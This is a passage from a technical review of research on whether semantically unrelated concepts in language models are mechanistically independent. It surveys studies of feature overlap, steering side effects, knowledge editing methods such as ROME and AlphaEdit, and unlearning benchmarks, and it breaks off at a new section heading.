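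The mildest test changed only the prompt. Gong and colleagues put a snippet of text that activates an interfering feature before an unfinished sentence, and counted how often this lifted words of the target type into the model's 30 likeliest predictions. They took the interfering features from the two small models and tried the text on larger ones. For places, the success rates were:

| Model | Text for the target itself | High-interference text | Random text |
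|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, high-interference text did 2.5 points better than random text, while the target's own text did 15.6 points better, so the unrelated text had about a sixth of the effect. The Gemma result is hard to interpret because even text about places did no better than random text. Of the eight word types, only places, numbers and science carried over well to the larger models. For colours, high-interference text did one point better than random text in Llama-3.1-8B and two points worse in Gemma-2-9B. Unrelated text in a prompt seems to have a small and unreliable effect, even where steering along the same features has a clear effect.

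### Hidden relations or arbitrary overlap?

Random packing cannot explain the strongest overlaps. Pythia-70M has activation vectors of 512 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.044. Chance would almost never produce a value nine times as large, 0.4, even among the half a billion pairs in one layer. Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs that had interference above 0.4, description similarity below 0.2, and a counterpart in the other model. Something in the training text, or in the way SAEs divide up activations, must have made these directions overlap.

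Gong and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, whether each pair of features had any deeper relation. At least one model found a plausible relation in only 27.7% of pairs. Some of these relations were coincidences of spelling, such as the one between a feature for playing cards and a feature for economics papers by an author named Card. In other pairs, a possible link emerged only later. For example, both models called "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration unrelated, but the researchers suggest that accounts of the composer's deafness might connect them.

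The 27.7% is hard to interpret by itself, because the same models might also find relations between features that barely overlap. For comparison, Gong and colleagues matched 3,800 high-interference pairs with low-interference pairs whose descriptions were about equally similar, and asked GPT-5-mini to choose the more related pair in each match. It chose the high-interference pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

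If GPT-5-mini recognised a real relation in a share p of the high-interference pairs and guessed on the rest, then p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.643, so p ≈ 0.29. This is close to the 27.7% from the other test, but the samples and questions differed, and the match may be a coincidence. Under this assumption, hidden relations account for about three in ten of the strong overlaps, and the rest are either arbitrary or too obscure for a language model to recognise.

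Arbitrary overlap would be the bigger problem for inferring mechanistic independence from semantic unrelatedness, because no better measure of meaning could reveal it. Many overlaps recur in two separately trained models, which is some evidence that they are not arbitrary, because accidental connections in the toy model of Olah and colleagues differed from one training run to the next. But with so many candidate pairs, some overlaps would recur by chance.

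All of these results rely on short machine-written descriptions to measure meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the passages that activate each feature most strongly, so they can miss whatever the feature responds to more weakly. A bad description makes a feature look unrelated to everything. It also weakens the regression, because controlling for a noisy measure of meaning removes only part of meaning's effect, and the rest can be attributed to interference. Using DeepSeek-V3's descriptions for one layer gave the same pattern, but that model worked from the same kind of passages and probably missed some of the same things. The two models that judged deeper relations also agreed poorly. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect, was 0.41 for Pythia-70M and 0.22 for GPT-2-Small. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs would be a better check.

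### Overlap that follows human associations

Gong and colleagues looked for pairs of concepts whose similarity in meaning does not match the similarity of their directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) instead examined 28 everyday scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and found that the two kinds of similarity mostly match.

They worked with the vectors that represent words at the network's input. To get a direction for each scale, they averaged the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites. They then moved a word such as "winter" along one scale, by 35% of its vector's length, and asked the model to place the word on another scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind.

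Across pairs of scales, the size of these off-target effects was proportional to cosine similarity. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the most closely aligned scales shifted by about 10 percentage points, and the effects were weaker but still clear in models with 12 and 27 billion weights. The cosine similarities also correlated at 0.76 with the associations people showed when rating 301 words on the same scales. Many pairs of scales were nearly perpendicular, with similarities below 0.05, and moving a word along one scale in such a pair had little effect on the other.

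This supports the weak form of the inference, since the model's spillover was mostly between concepts that people also associate. But the scales all use common adjectives that people apply to the same things, and many share a sense of good or bad, so the study provides little evidence about subjects as far apart as plumbing and medieval poetry.

Directions can also overlap because of the examples used to find them. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the researchers used different speakers for each direction. Anger and surprise still overlapped heavily. Anger directions built from different speakers had a similarity of 0.65 to each other and 0.60 to surprise directions, so steering towards anger could hardly avoid steering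 towards surprise. Sadness was far from every other emotion.

### Steering whole behaviours

Side effects are harder to predict when steering targets a behaviour, such as being concise, and the model writes a full answer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of about 50 behaviours in three models. Another model then rated the answers on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points.

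Similarity between the written definitions of two behaviours barely predicted these effects, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the weak form, because knowing that two behaviours had little in common gave almost no reason to expect less spillover. However, the text comparison seems to have counted shared words, which is cruder than using an embedding, and all 67 behaviours are things an assistant does when answering, so no two are as remote from each other as two unrelated subjects can be.

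A single pattern, the contrast between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in steering's side effects. For example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised ratings for initiative by 1.09 points. This looks like the shared-machinery route, since many behaviours with different definitions depend on how much the model elaborates. Still, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

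Cosine similarity predicted the effects better than the definitions did, but still poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effects often depended on which of the two concepts was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

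Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found something similar with seven behaviours in four models, one of which Ong and colleagues had also steered. Over 1,176 measurements, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect on another behaviour. When Raj compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04.

These results are compatible with the proportional effects that Kozlowski and colleagues found. Their test asked the model to choose between two opposite words on a scale whose direction they had measured. In a full answer, the change has many more chances to grow, fade or turn into something else. Ong and colleagues improved their forecasts by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through the next few layers. For the largest predicted effects, they got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.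 The size of an effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours shift easily whatever is steered.

How independent two behaviours are may depend on the steering method. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares methods for finding a steering direction. When two of them targeted the same type of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, one reduced a second type and the other made it worse. Applying steering only when certain conditions were met often reduced side effects while keeping most of the intended effect.

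Fine-tuning can also change how steering affects unrelated outputs. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. This mainly reduced stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly reduced unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate scores did not show this difference. They hypothesize that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours by making activations point in more similar directions.

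In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked two unrelated preferences by training a model on documents about a fictitious character who loves both owls and acacia trees. When instructed to prefer owls, the model named the acacia as its favourite tree 56% of the time. The same instructions never had this effect on a model that had not seen the documents. Steering the model towards one behaviour could also bring out the other. The documents did not make owls and acacias any closer in meaning, so comparing embeddings of the two behaviours' descriptions could not have revealed the link.

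### Side effects behind a steady benchmark

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found a range of strengths in which MMLU scores barely changed. Within that range, strengthening a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion affected answers about immigration more than a feature specifically about immigration did. The subjects in each pair are related, but Anthropic concludes more generally that a feature's label, which describes when the feature is active, need not match the feature's effect on the output.

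Stronger steering usually has larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 steering methods on two models, and side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

Raj tested whether limiting the damage from steering on a few benchmarks also limits it on others. He chose steering strengths that should lower accuracy by at most three percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag and a science test, and 44 of the 55 settings that involved any steering stayed within that limit on new questions. But accuracy fell by 10 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems which he had not used to choose the strengths. This average is more reliable than the results for individual settings, because he used only 64 problems per setting. The drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

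Steering may harm mathematics more because its answers take several steps, while the protected tests only require choosing among given options. If steering spoils 2% of single steps, it will spoil about 10% of five-step solutions. The loss would then depend more on the form of the task than on how unrelated its meaning is to the behaviour Raj steered.

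## Does editing one fact disturb unrelated facts?

Knowledge editing tests independence in a network's weights, whereas steering tests it in the activations. The best-known editing methods change a weight matrix by an explicit formula, so we can calculate an edit's direct effect on other facts.

### What a rank-one edit does to other facts

ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes one fact by modifying one weight matrix, W, in an MLP block partway through the network. The block's first matrix produces a long vector of activations, and W, the second, turns that vector into the output that the block adds to the shared vector. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. A subject's key k is the long vector at the last piece of the subject's name, and its value is Wk, the output that W produces from k. To make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an engineer changes W so that the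 tower's existing key k* produces a new value v*.

Many matrices would turn k* into v*. ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for existing keys the least, measured by total squared error. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive it in full:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the covariance of the keys, which researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. The correction has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives v*, as intended. Multiplying it by any other key k gives

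Ŵk − Wk = p (v* − Wk*), where p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every other subject, including those unrelated to towers or cities, therefore receives the edit's value change multiplied by the overlap p. A subject is unaffected only if p is zero.

The matrix C matters because keys have a lot in common, and the formula gives less weight to whatever most keys share. Suppose that keys have two entries, and that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first entry tends to be large for every subject. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But k*ᵀC⁻¹k is 10 × 10/100 − 1 × 1/1 = 0, so editing one subject has no effect on the other.

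A small overlap usually does little harm after one edit, but the effects of many edits can add up. If the overlap p is 0.1, an unrelated subject receives a tenth of the change that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, which will usually be too little to alter an answer. If an engineer makes 100 edits of equal size, each overlapping with this subject by 0.1 with a random sign, the total disturbance is much larger. As with overlapping features, the sum grows with the square root of the number of contributions, so it reaches about √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is as large as a direct edit to the subject. In general this takes about 1/p² edits, or 10,000 for an overlap of 0.01. If all the contributions had the same sign, it would take only 1/p edits, or ten when p is 0.1.

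### How large are the overlaps in real models?

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p between 128 facts in 11 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They found nonzero overlaps, which they call knowledge superposition, in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero and a few were large. The overlaps clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, so those models should tolerate more edits.

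In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, 14 ordered pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00. The next highest value was 0.13, and all but 20 of the 16,256 pairs had an overlap of 0.07 or less. Hu and colleagues attribute the extreme values to a close relation between the facts. For example, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky are both native speakers of Russian, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 are both operating systems.

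Spelling is probably a better explanation, because the two names in each of these pairs end in the same letters or digits. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP block receives only the current piece of a word, and two names with the same last piece have identical keys there. The Honda CBX, a motorcycle, and *Final Fantasy X*, a video game, have little in common except the letter X, so their overlap of 0.37 in GPT-2 Large and 0.12 in GPT-J also fits this explanation. Shared spelling is a hidden relation, like the one the word "bank" creates between finance and rivers.

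These pairs show that keys can overlap regardless of meaning, but not how much damage the overlap does in practice. Engineers usually edit somewhat later layers, where the keys also reflect the surrounding words. Hu and colleagues found more superposition in later layers, though they give named examples only for the first layer.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit many facts at once, can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly applied ROME to GPT-J, its confidence in unrelated facts fell steadily until it forgot them. Their derivation makes superposition a plausible cause, but the experiment didn't compare facts with high and low overlaps, so it can't rule out other causes, such as damage that affects every fact alike. They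 also write that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. Linear growth would require the edits' contributions to point in a consistent direction, but the overlaps they measured average about zero, which suggests slower growth.

### Which other facts should change?

Some spillover from an edit is desirable. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a new team, the model should also update the league he plays in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such logically implied changes "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether a model makes these changes and leaves other facts alone. One of its six criteria, relation specificity, covers facts about the same subject that the edit should not affect. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name the same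 mother.

The tests included only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After ROME edits to popular subjects, LLaMA-7B answered 20.6% of the relation specificity questions correctly. It answered 78.0% correctly when Cohen and colleagues left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". In a sample of 200 failures across all the criteria after ROME edits to this model, it gave its old answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or irrelevant text in the rest.

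The key-value formula suggests why facts about the same subject are so fragile. These models read from left to right, so words after a name cannot affect the activations at the name. "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" therefore produce exactly the same key at "DiCaprio". The overlap is 1, and the edited layer's output at the name changes by the same amount for both. Only later layers can distinguish the two questions. (Words before the name can make the keys differ, as in "The native language of Leonardo DiCaprio".)

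In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how this damage varies. They made single edits to GPT-J with five methods, which changed, on average, 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. They then divided the edits into thirds by the cosine similarity between the edited fact's key and the keys of the facts to be preserved. The more similar the keys were, the more facts the model lost. Losses tracked the clustering of the preserved facts' own keys even more clearly.

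This is some evidence that key overlap predicts damage, as the formula implies, but it is correlational because Huang and colleagues did not vary the overlap themselves. They also measured overlap with ordinary cosine similarity, which does not discount what most keys share.

These results provide little evidence about semantically unrelated facts. The facts about who Prince's mother and brother are may be logically independent in the relevant sense, but they are related in meaning. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that RippleEdits does not check distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. They add that such a test would be hard to build because there are so many facts to consider.

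### Gradients and contradictory facts

Since the dot product of two gradients predicts how a small training step on one example affects another, it might also predict which facts change together after an edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this with a measure they call GradSim:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

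Here P is the probability that the unedited model gives to an answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The study used ROME and MEMIT on two models and compared GradSim with how well an edit had spread to the facts it logically implied. The correlation reached 0.85.

When the logical relation between two statements did not match the similarity of their gradients (GradSim), the effects of an edit followed the gradients. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", which contradicts the edit. The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, and the model's probabilities for them rose together. When asked which language he speaks, edited models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the wrong answer had a much higher GradSim with the edit than the right one did. Statements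 with the same meaning could also have dissimilar gradients. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the same fact had a GradSim near zero between the two languages, and an edit made in one mostly failed to appear in the other.

Qin and colleagues expect logically unrelated facts with similar gradients to change together too, but these cases all involve closely connected statements. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability. They think this confirms that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change, but it also means that GradSim did not predict unwanted damage. Huang and colleagues similarly found that gradient similarity was associated more with desirable changes than with losses. The high correlation that Qin and colleagues found in other cases may partly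 reflect whether the edits worked at all, because the data points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits.

### Different edits, the same mechanism

The key-value account treats each edit as a change to one entry in a store. Later work suggests that very different edits depend on the same mechanism. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of facts in three models and looked for a single set of weights that all the edits depended on. They trained one mask, which lists positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, so that the model would again favour its original answers. They also penalised the mask for removing many weights or otherwise changing the model's behaviour.

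For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, a mask that set 10% of the matrix to zero reversed 83% of the edits used to train it and 82% of new ones. Across the three models and both editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, the mask reversed 82 to 90% of the training edits and 68 to 82% of new ones. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, such as a person's native language, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

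Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times as large as normal. Later attention heads then gave this signal too much weight, which overrode the original fact. The later MLP blocks behaved much as they had before the edit, which suggests that the model still contained the original fact. With the mask in place, the attention effect disappeared. Applying the mask while making new ROME edits lowered their success rate from 98% to 38%, so most edits needed the masked weights.

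This shows that both edits rely on the same weights to override the model's usual answer, but not that editing a fact about a chemist changes what the model says about a footballer. If the edits also push the activations in similar directions, their side effects will cancel less than in the random-sign example, and damage will build up faster. The mask locates shared positions in the matrix, which is only indirect evidence of shared directions.

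The same experiments show that one edit can harm a model's handling of text in general. Single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL raised its average perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly it predicts their text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and in extreme cases raised perplexity to over a million. The mask reduced the average to 25.7. Perplexity rose much less in newer models, from 9.46 to 9.59 in a Llama model with three billion weights and from 7.43 to 8.07 in a Qwen model with seven billion. Whether one edit disturbs distant subjects evidently depends on the model as well as the method.

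### Can an edit avoid the other keys?

Designers of editing methods have a direct reply to the overlap problem, which is to remove the part of an edit that acts on other keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then multiply the change to the weights, Δ, by a projection matrix P that removes every direction these keys use. Since P K₀ = 0,

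(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

and the layer's output for all the sampled facts stays exactly the same, however large the edit.

The guarantee is weaker in practice. Keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the keys use it very little. Facts outside the sample are protected only to the extent that their keys lie in the same directions as the sampled keys. The projection also can't separate two facts that share a key. If it removed DiCaprio's key to protect his native language, it would also block an edit to his citizenship. This may be why AlphaEdit lost 71.2% of the nearby facts in Huang and colleagues' single-edit tests, more than any of the other four methods.

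AlphaEdit does clearly better than MEMIT on the more usual test of specificity, which uses CounterFact, a standard set of false facts to insert. The test questions are about similar subjects that had the same original answer. For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the original answer remained more probable than the inserted one on 67.9% of these questions with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% before editing.

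In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) argue that AlphaEdit restricts the final change to the weights but not the key and value used to calculate it. A key mixes features specific to one subject with features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. Park et al. estimated the shared features from the keys of 10,000 subjects and removed them from the key before editing. They also confined the value change to two directions, chosen to make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. On questions about neighbouring subjects, 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's update passed through shared features, compared with 68% for MEMIT and 2% for SUIT. Much of the spillover in the older methods therefore seems to come from features that subjects share regardless of topic.

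Park and colleagues also used a stricter measure of specificity, in which the model must produce its original answer. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 31.0% and SUIT 74.2%. On the older measure, which only compares the probabilities of the right answer and the inserted one, they scored 72.7% and 84.4%. The older measure missed most of AlphaEdit's damage because a model can stop giving the right answer even when the inserted one has not become more probable. After 5,000 edits, the strict scores fell to 12.8% for AlphaEdit and 19.5% for SUIT, so SUIT mostly delayed the damage.

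The gains are less impressive on RippleEdits. Park and colleagues made 100 single edits to popular subjects and obtained these accuracies:

| What the edited model should do | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update facts that follow logically | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Combine the new fact with facts about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Use the new fact when a question describes the subject indirectly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
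| Use the new fact under the subject's other names | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep other correct answers to the same question | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the subject's other facts (relation specificity) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

Both newer methods still lost 40 to 50% of the subject's other facts after a single edit, and SUIT did worse than AlphaEdit. Removing features that many subjects share cannot stop an edit to one fact from disturbing other facts about the same subject. Both methods also failed completely on indirect questions. One such question, after an edit to Prince's siblings, is who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are. The name "Prince" does not appear in that question, so the edited key may never arise at the layer that holds the edit.

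Huang and colleagues report higher scores for logical consequences, around 60% for both AlphaEdit and SUIT on LLaMA3-8B, but they also gave every method the implied facts to edit. Relation specificity was 55.7% for AlphaEdit and 58.2% for SUIT. Their own method plans the changes to neighbouring facts together and rejects edits that look risky, which raised relation specificity to 72.4%. It rejected 3.7% of requested edits.

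### What reaches distant subjects?

After the 1,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the average score on MMLU and five tests of language understanding fell only slightly, from 63.4 to 62.2 with AlphaEdit and to 63.0 with SUIT. MEMIT, which had preserved just 28.2% of neighbouring answers on the strict measure, still scored 60.8. The weak form of the inference predicts this pattern of heavy losses near the edit and small losses elsewhere. However, the language tests mostly measure judgements such as whether a sentence is grammatical, so they could miss the loss of many individual facts.

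A second set of edits, zsRE, includes questions outside each edit's scope. On the standard measure, which compares answers with the dataset's own, Fang and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B scored 31.9% before 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and 32.6% afterwards. Park and colleagues instead compared the model's answers before and after editing. After 1,000 edits, even the first word or word piece was the same in only 31.2% of answers with AlphaEdit and 51.9% with SUIT. Some of these changes may be harmless rewording, because the model often starts with a word such as "the" or "he".

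In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the method's main scores, then extended the test to 10,000 edited facts. Performance held up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families. In models that started with good abilities, many edits lowered scores on reading comprehension and common sense, and worsened decisions about which requests to refuse. Facts about people and places have little semantic connection to refusing requests, so the worse refusal decisions are spillover to a distant behaviour. But they appeared only after thousands of edits and alongside a broad decline, which points to general damage more than to a particular link between the edited facts and refusals.

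## Does unlearning one subject remove only that subject?

Unlearning usually targets a whole subject, whereas knowledge editing targets single facts. Unlearning can fail by removing other knowledge as well, or by leaving some of the target knowledge in place because other knowledge supports it. A loss of unrelated knowledge is direct evidence against inferring mechanistic independence from semantic unrelatedness. Surviving target knowledge is weaker evidence, because the knowledge that supports it is usually related to the target.

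### What the objective protects

Most methods that unlearn by fine-tuning minimise a combination of two losses, which Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, write as

L(θ) = −L_f(θ) + λ L_r(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L_f is the loss on the text to forget, L_r is the loss on the text to retain, and λ sets how much the text to retain counts. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at the text to forget, while the L_r term keeps it good at the text to retain.

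For a small training step, the dot-product formula for gradients gives the effect on any other example x′:

change in loss on x′ ≈ η (g_f · g′ − λ g_r · g′)

The three gradients belong to the forgotten text, the retained text and x′. Suppose the forgotten text has the gradient (1, 0) and x′, a question about poetry, has the gradient (0.3, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the forget term raises the loss on the poetry question by 0.03. If the retained text has the gradient (0, 0.5) and λ is 1, the retain term cancels this rise exactly. But if the retained text's gradient is perpendicular to that of the poetry question, the loss rises by 0.03 however large λ is. The retain term therefore protects whatever shares gradients with the retained text, which may not include every subject an engineer wants to keep.

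The retain term also corrects damage more than it prevents it. A common variant penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retained text, so its gradient is zero until those predictions change, and it never corrects damage that doesn't affect them.

Bushipaka and colleagues made a model forget 20 little-known people to study which text it should retain. To make it forget that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, for example, an engineer could train the model to retain facts about Florence, facts about other Italian historians, or both. They concluded that using only one of these kinds of facts is suboptimal. The common practice of pairing each example to forget with one example to retain also worked poorly. With 98 examples to forget and four passes through the data, this pairing uses at most 392 of the 1,801 examples to retain.

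*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller effect. When the researchers replaced retained text about the target's neighbours with general Wikipedia text, the model's score on those neighbours fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

### Accuracy and distance from the target

The best evidence in unlearning research for the weak form of the inference comes from RippleBench. Rinberg and colleagues reduced the 1,273 biology questions in the WMDP benchmark to 584 topics and retrieved the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, which gave about 353,000 different questions. For every distance d, they calculated

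R(d) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after) over articles at distance d

For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include one on influenza A. Articles ranked between 250 and 500 cover subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 include subjects as remote as Berkeley DB, which is database software.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell sharply near the target subject with all eight and recovered farther from it with all but two. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject. The two exceptions were TAR, which also tries to make the unlearning hard to reverse, and GradDiff, which uses the two-part objective in its simplest form. Their accuracy loss was about the same at every distance, which suggested general damage.

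The curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves in Llama3-8B and three other models, the largest with 34 billion weights. But the curves show averages, so each model may have gotten worse on different articles.

All eight methods caused some loss even far from the target, but part of this may come from how the benchmark measures distance. The target is a whole field, so an article far from one of its topics may be close to another. The benchmark counts each question once for every topic that retrieves its article, about eight times on average, so some losses at the far end of the curve probably come from articles near a different forgotten topic. This would make the inference from semantic unrelatedness to mechanistic independence look less reliable than it is.

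Other features of the benchmark could also hide damage from unlearning. Each point on the curve averages roughly 2,700 questions, so the complete loss of a few distant articles would hardly show. The correct answer is C for 44% of the questions, so a badly damaged model that always chose C would still score 44%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias does not affect the comparison because both models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning does not change the model's tendency to choose certain letters.

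Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics or their closest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. The gap is substantially smaller when they plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank, because the first few ranks cover only tiny differences in similarity. The two sets may also differ in kind, since the WMDP questions test specialised hazardous knowledge and the new ones test facts from encyclopedia articles. Paid workers found that the quality of the new questions did not vary with distance from the target, but the workers did not compare these questions with the WMDP ones.

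### The same question about a different subject

If a question's wording matters when its subject is close to the forgotten one, it may also matter when the subject is unrelated. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested this by making one model forget ten famous people and another forget some invented authors. After forgetting J. K. Rowling, for example, a model might do worse on questions about another writer, such as Mark Twain, or someone associated with her, such as Emma Watson. Chang and Lee added questions with the same form as the forgotten ones but about people with no such connection, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

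They measured form by replacing names with placeholders and counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer question

Changing "When was X born?" to "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88.

Losses were largest on questions with the same form as the forgotten ones in both experiments. They were roughly equal on questions about people in the same profession and questions about close associates. Losses were worst when a question had both the same form as the forgotten ones and a related subject. Among questions with the same form, losses under most methods were larger for those about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters than for those about other people, even though the forgotten subjects were all people.

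This is strong evidence that topic alone poorly predicts what a model will lose. The cause is less clear, because questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same sentence pattern as a question about Rowling's birth, and both ask for a date of birth. When Chang and Lee reworded each test question in three ways, the same-form group still lost more. If syntax alone were responsible, rewording should have removed much of the difference. The kind of fact may therefore matter as much as the sentence pattern, and an embedding of the whole question, unlike a topic label, might partly capture what kind of fact is being asked for.

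Chang and Lee also found that gradients grew faster on same-form questions during unlearning. This is weak evidence about the mechanism because they measured the gradients' size, not their overlap, and gradients tend to grow on any question a model is getting worse at.

Experiments that vary the retained text give better evidence. Retaining same-form questions preserved performance on other same-form questions better than retaining text about related people did, by 14.7 percentage points with one retain loss and 7.35 with another. It also preserved performance on related people about as well as retaining text about them did, and sometimes better. This follows from the formula if form determines much of the overlap between gradients, as it did in the measurements by Kim and colleagues. The experiments cover only the unlearning of people, in models with seven or eight billion weights, so the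 effect may differ for a broad field such as virology.

### Ordinary words

Text about any subject consists mostly of words that have nothing to do with it. To make a model forget that John Doe is a carpenter, an engineer may lower the probability of "carpenter" after a question about Doe's job, but the word should stay just as likely in an article about furniture. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular method that trains the model against the answers it should forget. They measured the probability of words from the forget set in 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages.

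The probabilities were 0.12 lower on average than in a model that had never seen the forgotten text. Many fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Such spillover can reach any subject, because every subject uses the same common words. Multiple-choice tests could easily miss it, since the model only has to choose an option.

But this loss is avoidable. Scholten and colleagues' own method samples several answers from the model, favours those that differ from the model's original answer, and trains on them. It never trains against the correct answers. This method did not systematically change the probabilities of the same words.

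A simpler remedy is to unlearn only some of the words. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* that this removed the target while preserving performance on retained text. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* that models tend to be less certain about informative words than about structural ones, and used this to concentrate unlearning on the informative words. Their method made models forget the target more effectively and did less damage than earlier methods that select individual words.

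### Entities that nobody asked to remove

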